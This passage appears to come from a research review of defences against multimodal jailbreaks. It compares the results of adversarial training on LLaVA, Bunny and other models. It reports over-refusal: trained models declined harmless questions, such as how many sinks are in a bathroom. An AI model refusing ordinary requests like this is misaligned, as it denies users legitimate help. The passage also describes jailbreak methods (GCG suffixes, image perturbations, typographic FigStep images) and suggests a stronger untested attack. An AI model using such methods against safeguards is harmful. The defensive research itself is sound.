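Here $F_p$ maps an image to its projected features, and training changes only the projection layer's weights. This resembles FARE, but applied one stage later in the model. In the joint version, the pixel search instead optimizes for a target output, and training updates both the projection layer and the language model so that the model refuses the altered request but still answers ordinary ones.

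The method also adjusts the balance between these two goals during training. It keeps a moving average of each loss and weights each loss in proportion to its average, so training concentrates on the goal with the higher average loss. For example, if the ordinary loss has averaged 0.5 and the adversarial loss 1.5, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

Averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell from 45.2 to 5.4 percent on LLaVA-7B, from 26.6 to 0.2 percent on the smaller Bunny model, and from 43.4 to 6.8 percent on mPLUG-Owl2. Adversarial training of the image encoder alone gave rates of 43.8, 26.6 and 32.0 percent on the same models. These attacks aren't a fair test of robust encoders, since none of them uses pixel noise. Three are text prompts, and the other two put words or pictures of harmful things in the image.

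#### What each half contributes

The ablation on Bunny, after one round of training, produced a strange result. The first three columns are text attacks, and the figures are success rates in percent:

| Training | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Query-relevant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 7 | 46 | 42 | 15 |
| Suffixes only (10 steps) | 40 | 23 | 45 | 14 | 14 |
| Pixels only (10 steps) | 0 | 15 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
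| Pixels (20 steps) and suffixes (10) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 23 | 2 |

Training on altered images alone lowered the average success rate of the text attacks from 25 to 7 percent, whereas training on text with GCG suffixes raised it to 36 percent. Ten steps of GCG may produce suffixes too weak to learn from. But every trained version also learned to refuse harmful requests, and the table doesn't include one trained to refuse without perturbations. The drop after image training could therefore come largely from the refusal training, although this wouldn't explain why suffix training failed.

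*E$^2$AT* also directly tests embedding perturbations in place of GCG's tokens. On LLaVA, with pixel noise in both cases, the average attack success rate was 12 percent with perturbed embeddings and 7 percent with real suffixes. Both versions stopped the logic and persuasion attacks completely. The embedding version did much worse against FigStep (41 percent compared with 7) but much better against query-relevant images (0 percent compared with 27).

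These differences may be mostly noise. LLaVA trained with 8/255 pixel perturbations and GCG suffixes appears in three of the paper's tables, each time with an accuracy of 57.7 percent. But FigStep's success rate against it is 18, 7 and 4 percent in those tables, and the success rate of query-relevant images is 0, 27 and 16 percent. If results for the same training recipe can vary this much, the experiment can't show whether real suffixes are better than perturbed embeddings.

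### Defences that don't perturb vectors

Several other recent defences change the model's input, its architecture or its training data. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the vulnerability to the continuous image channel. They add vector quantization, which replaces each image vector with an entry from a finite list, so a slight change to the pixels often has no effect. Quantization also masks the gradient, so a test has to include attacks that get around the masking.

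*SafePTR* prunes and then restores tokens to stop harmful ones from triggering a jailbreak. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* adjusts attention's stored keys and values while the model is answering to control how much each image token counts, without changing the model's weights. Neither method trains on adversarial noise in pixels, projected features, token embeddings or hidden layers.

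*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai and Liu, 2025) also trains a defender against an attacker, but the attacker generates whole inputs instead of embedding perturbations. The attacker is a second model trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks, and the defender trains on the ones it finds. Such an attacker might find new ways to phrase a request that small perturbations of the original wording would miss.

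### Do the models refuse too much?

A low attack success rate means little if the model also refuses harmless questions, which is a real risk with SafeMLLM. When Yin, Cao and colleagues left out the utility loss, GPT-4 Turbo rated MiniGPT-v4-13B's answers to ordinary questions 2.10 out of 10, compared with 6.81 for the full method. InstructBLIP-13B's rating fell from 7.34 to 1.97, while LLaVA-13B's hardly changed. In one example, the model refused on safety grounds to say how many sinks were in a bathroom.

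With the utility loss, the six models' average score rose from 28.1 to 29.3 on MM-Vet, a set of 217 questions about images. After CAT, the average was 27.1. Part of the rise may reflect style, since GPT-4 models both wrote the answers in the harmless training data and graded the test. InstructBLIP-7B's score for language generation rose from 17.6 to 26.3, but its score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5. A model that reads badly will also fail to read FigStep's question, but this can't explain the protection in LLaVA, whose reading scores did not fall.

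MM-Vet and the other utility test contain only questions about images, so they can't show whether the model refuses harmless text-only requests. They also can't show whether it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The lack of text-only questions matters because in SafeMLLM's training, every harmful request comes without an image and every harmless question comes with one, so a model could learn to refuse more readily when there is no image. A missing image isn't the only cue, since FigStep's requests include images and the attack still fails.

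*E$^2$AT* reports that training LLaVA to give one fixed apology caused over-refusal. FigStep's success rate fell to zero, but the model also apologised in reply to legitimate questions, and its accuracy on LLaVA-Bench fell to 50.5 percent, from 54.5 before training. Part of the apparent safety gain therefore came from refusing more often. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy was 57.7 percent and FigStep succeeded 18 percent of the time.

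Longer training similarly lowered Bunny's accuracy, which was 55.4 percent before training, 54.7 after one round, 52.7 after two, and 51.3 after three. FigStep succeeded 17 percent of the time after the first round and no longer worked after the second. The paper's main comparison seems to pair the accuracy from the first round with the attack results from a later one, so near-complete protection probably lowers accuracy by 3 or 4 points instead of the 0.7 shown in that comparison.

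Other defences have the same difficulty. In *SURE*, Gou, Dong and colleagues found that prompting the model to reason about safety helps somewhat against jailbreaks but significantly raises the refusal rate. Dai and Liu monitor the quality of SecTOW's training to limit refusals of harmless inputs.

### How hard were the attacks?

An attack designed for the original model may fail against an adversarially trained one only because nobody adapted it. Yin, Cao and colleagues therefore optimise their image noise and suffixes on the trained models. *E$^2$AT* tests attackers who know the defence. On LLaVA, their success rate fell from 98 to 8 percent with GCG, from 100 to 8 percent with AutoDAN and from 68 to 2 percent with BAP, which alters image and text together.

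Stronger attacks could still succeed more often. ImgJP ran for only 100 steps in the SafeMLLM tests, compared with the 10,000 that Schlarmann and colleagues used on LLaVA. ImgJP and GCG were also used to find a single image or suffix that would work on every request, which is harder than finding one for each. Both optimize for a reply that agrees to the request, which is what SafeMLLM trains models to resist. VAA partly addresses this last concern because it optimizes for toxic text in general, and it almost never succeeded even with 5,000 steps.

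None of SafeMLLM's six attacks adds optimised noise to an image with the request printed in it. Such an attack would remove the advantage of having the request in plain text, and the frozen encoder would be as easy to mislead as before.

The test sets are also small. GCG succeeded on none of the 100 requests tried per model, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent for any one model. FigStep succeeded on none of 50, so its true rate could be almost 6 percent. An attacker who can try thousands of requests would find failures at these rates.

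Yin, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested audio or video, and *E$^2$AT* offers no guarantee for other architectures or new kinds of attack. The models in both sets of experiments date from 2023 or early 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters.
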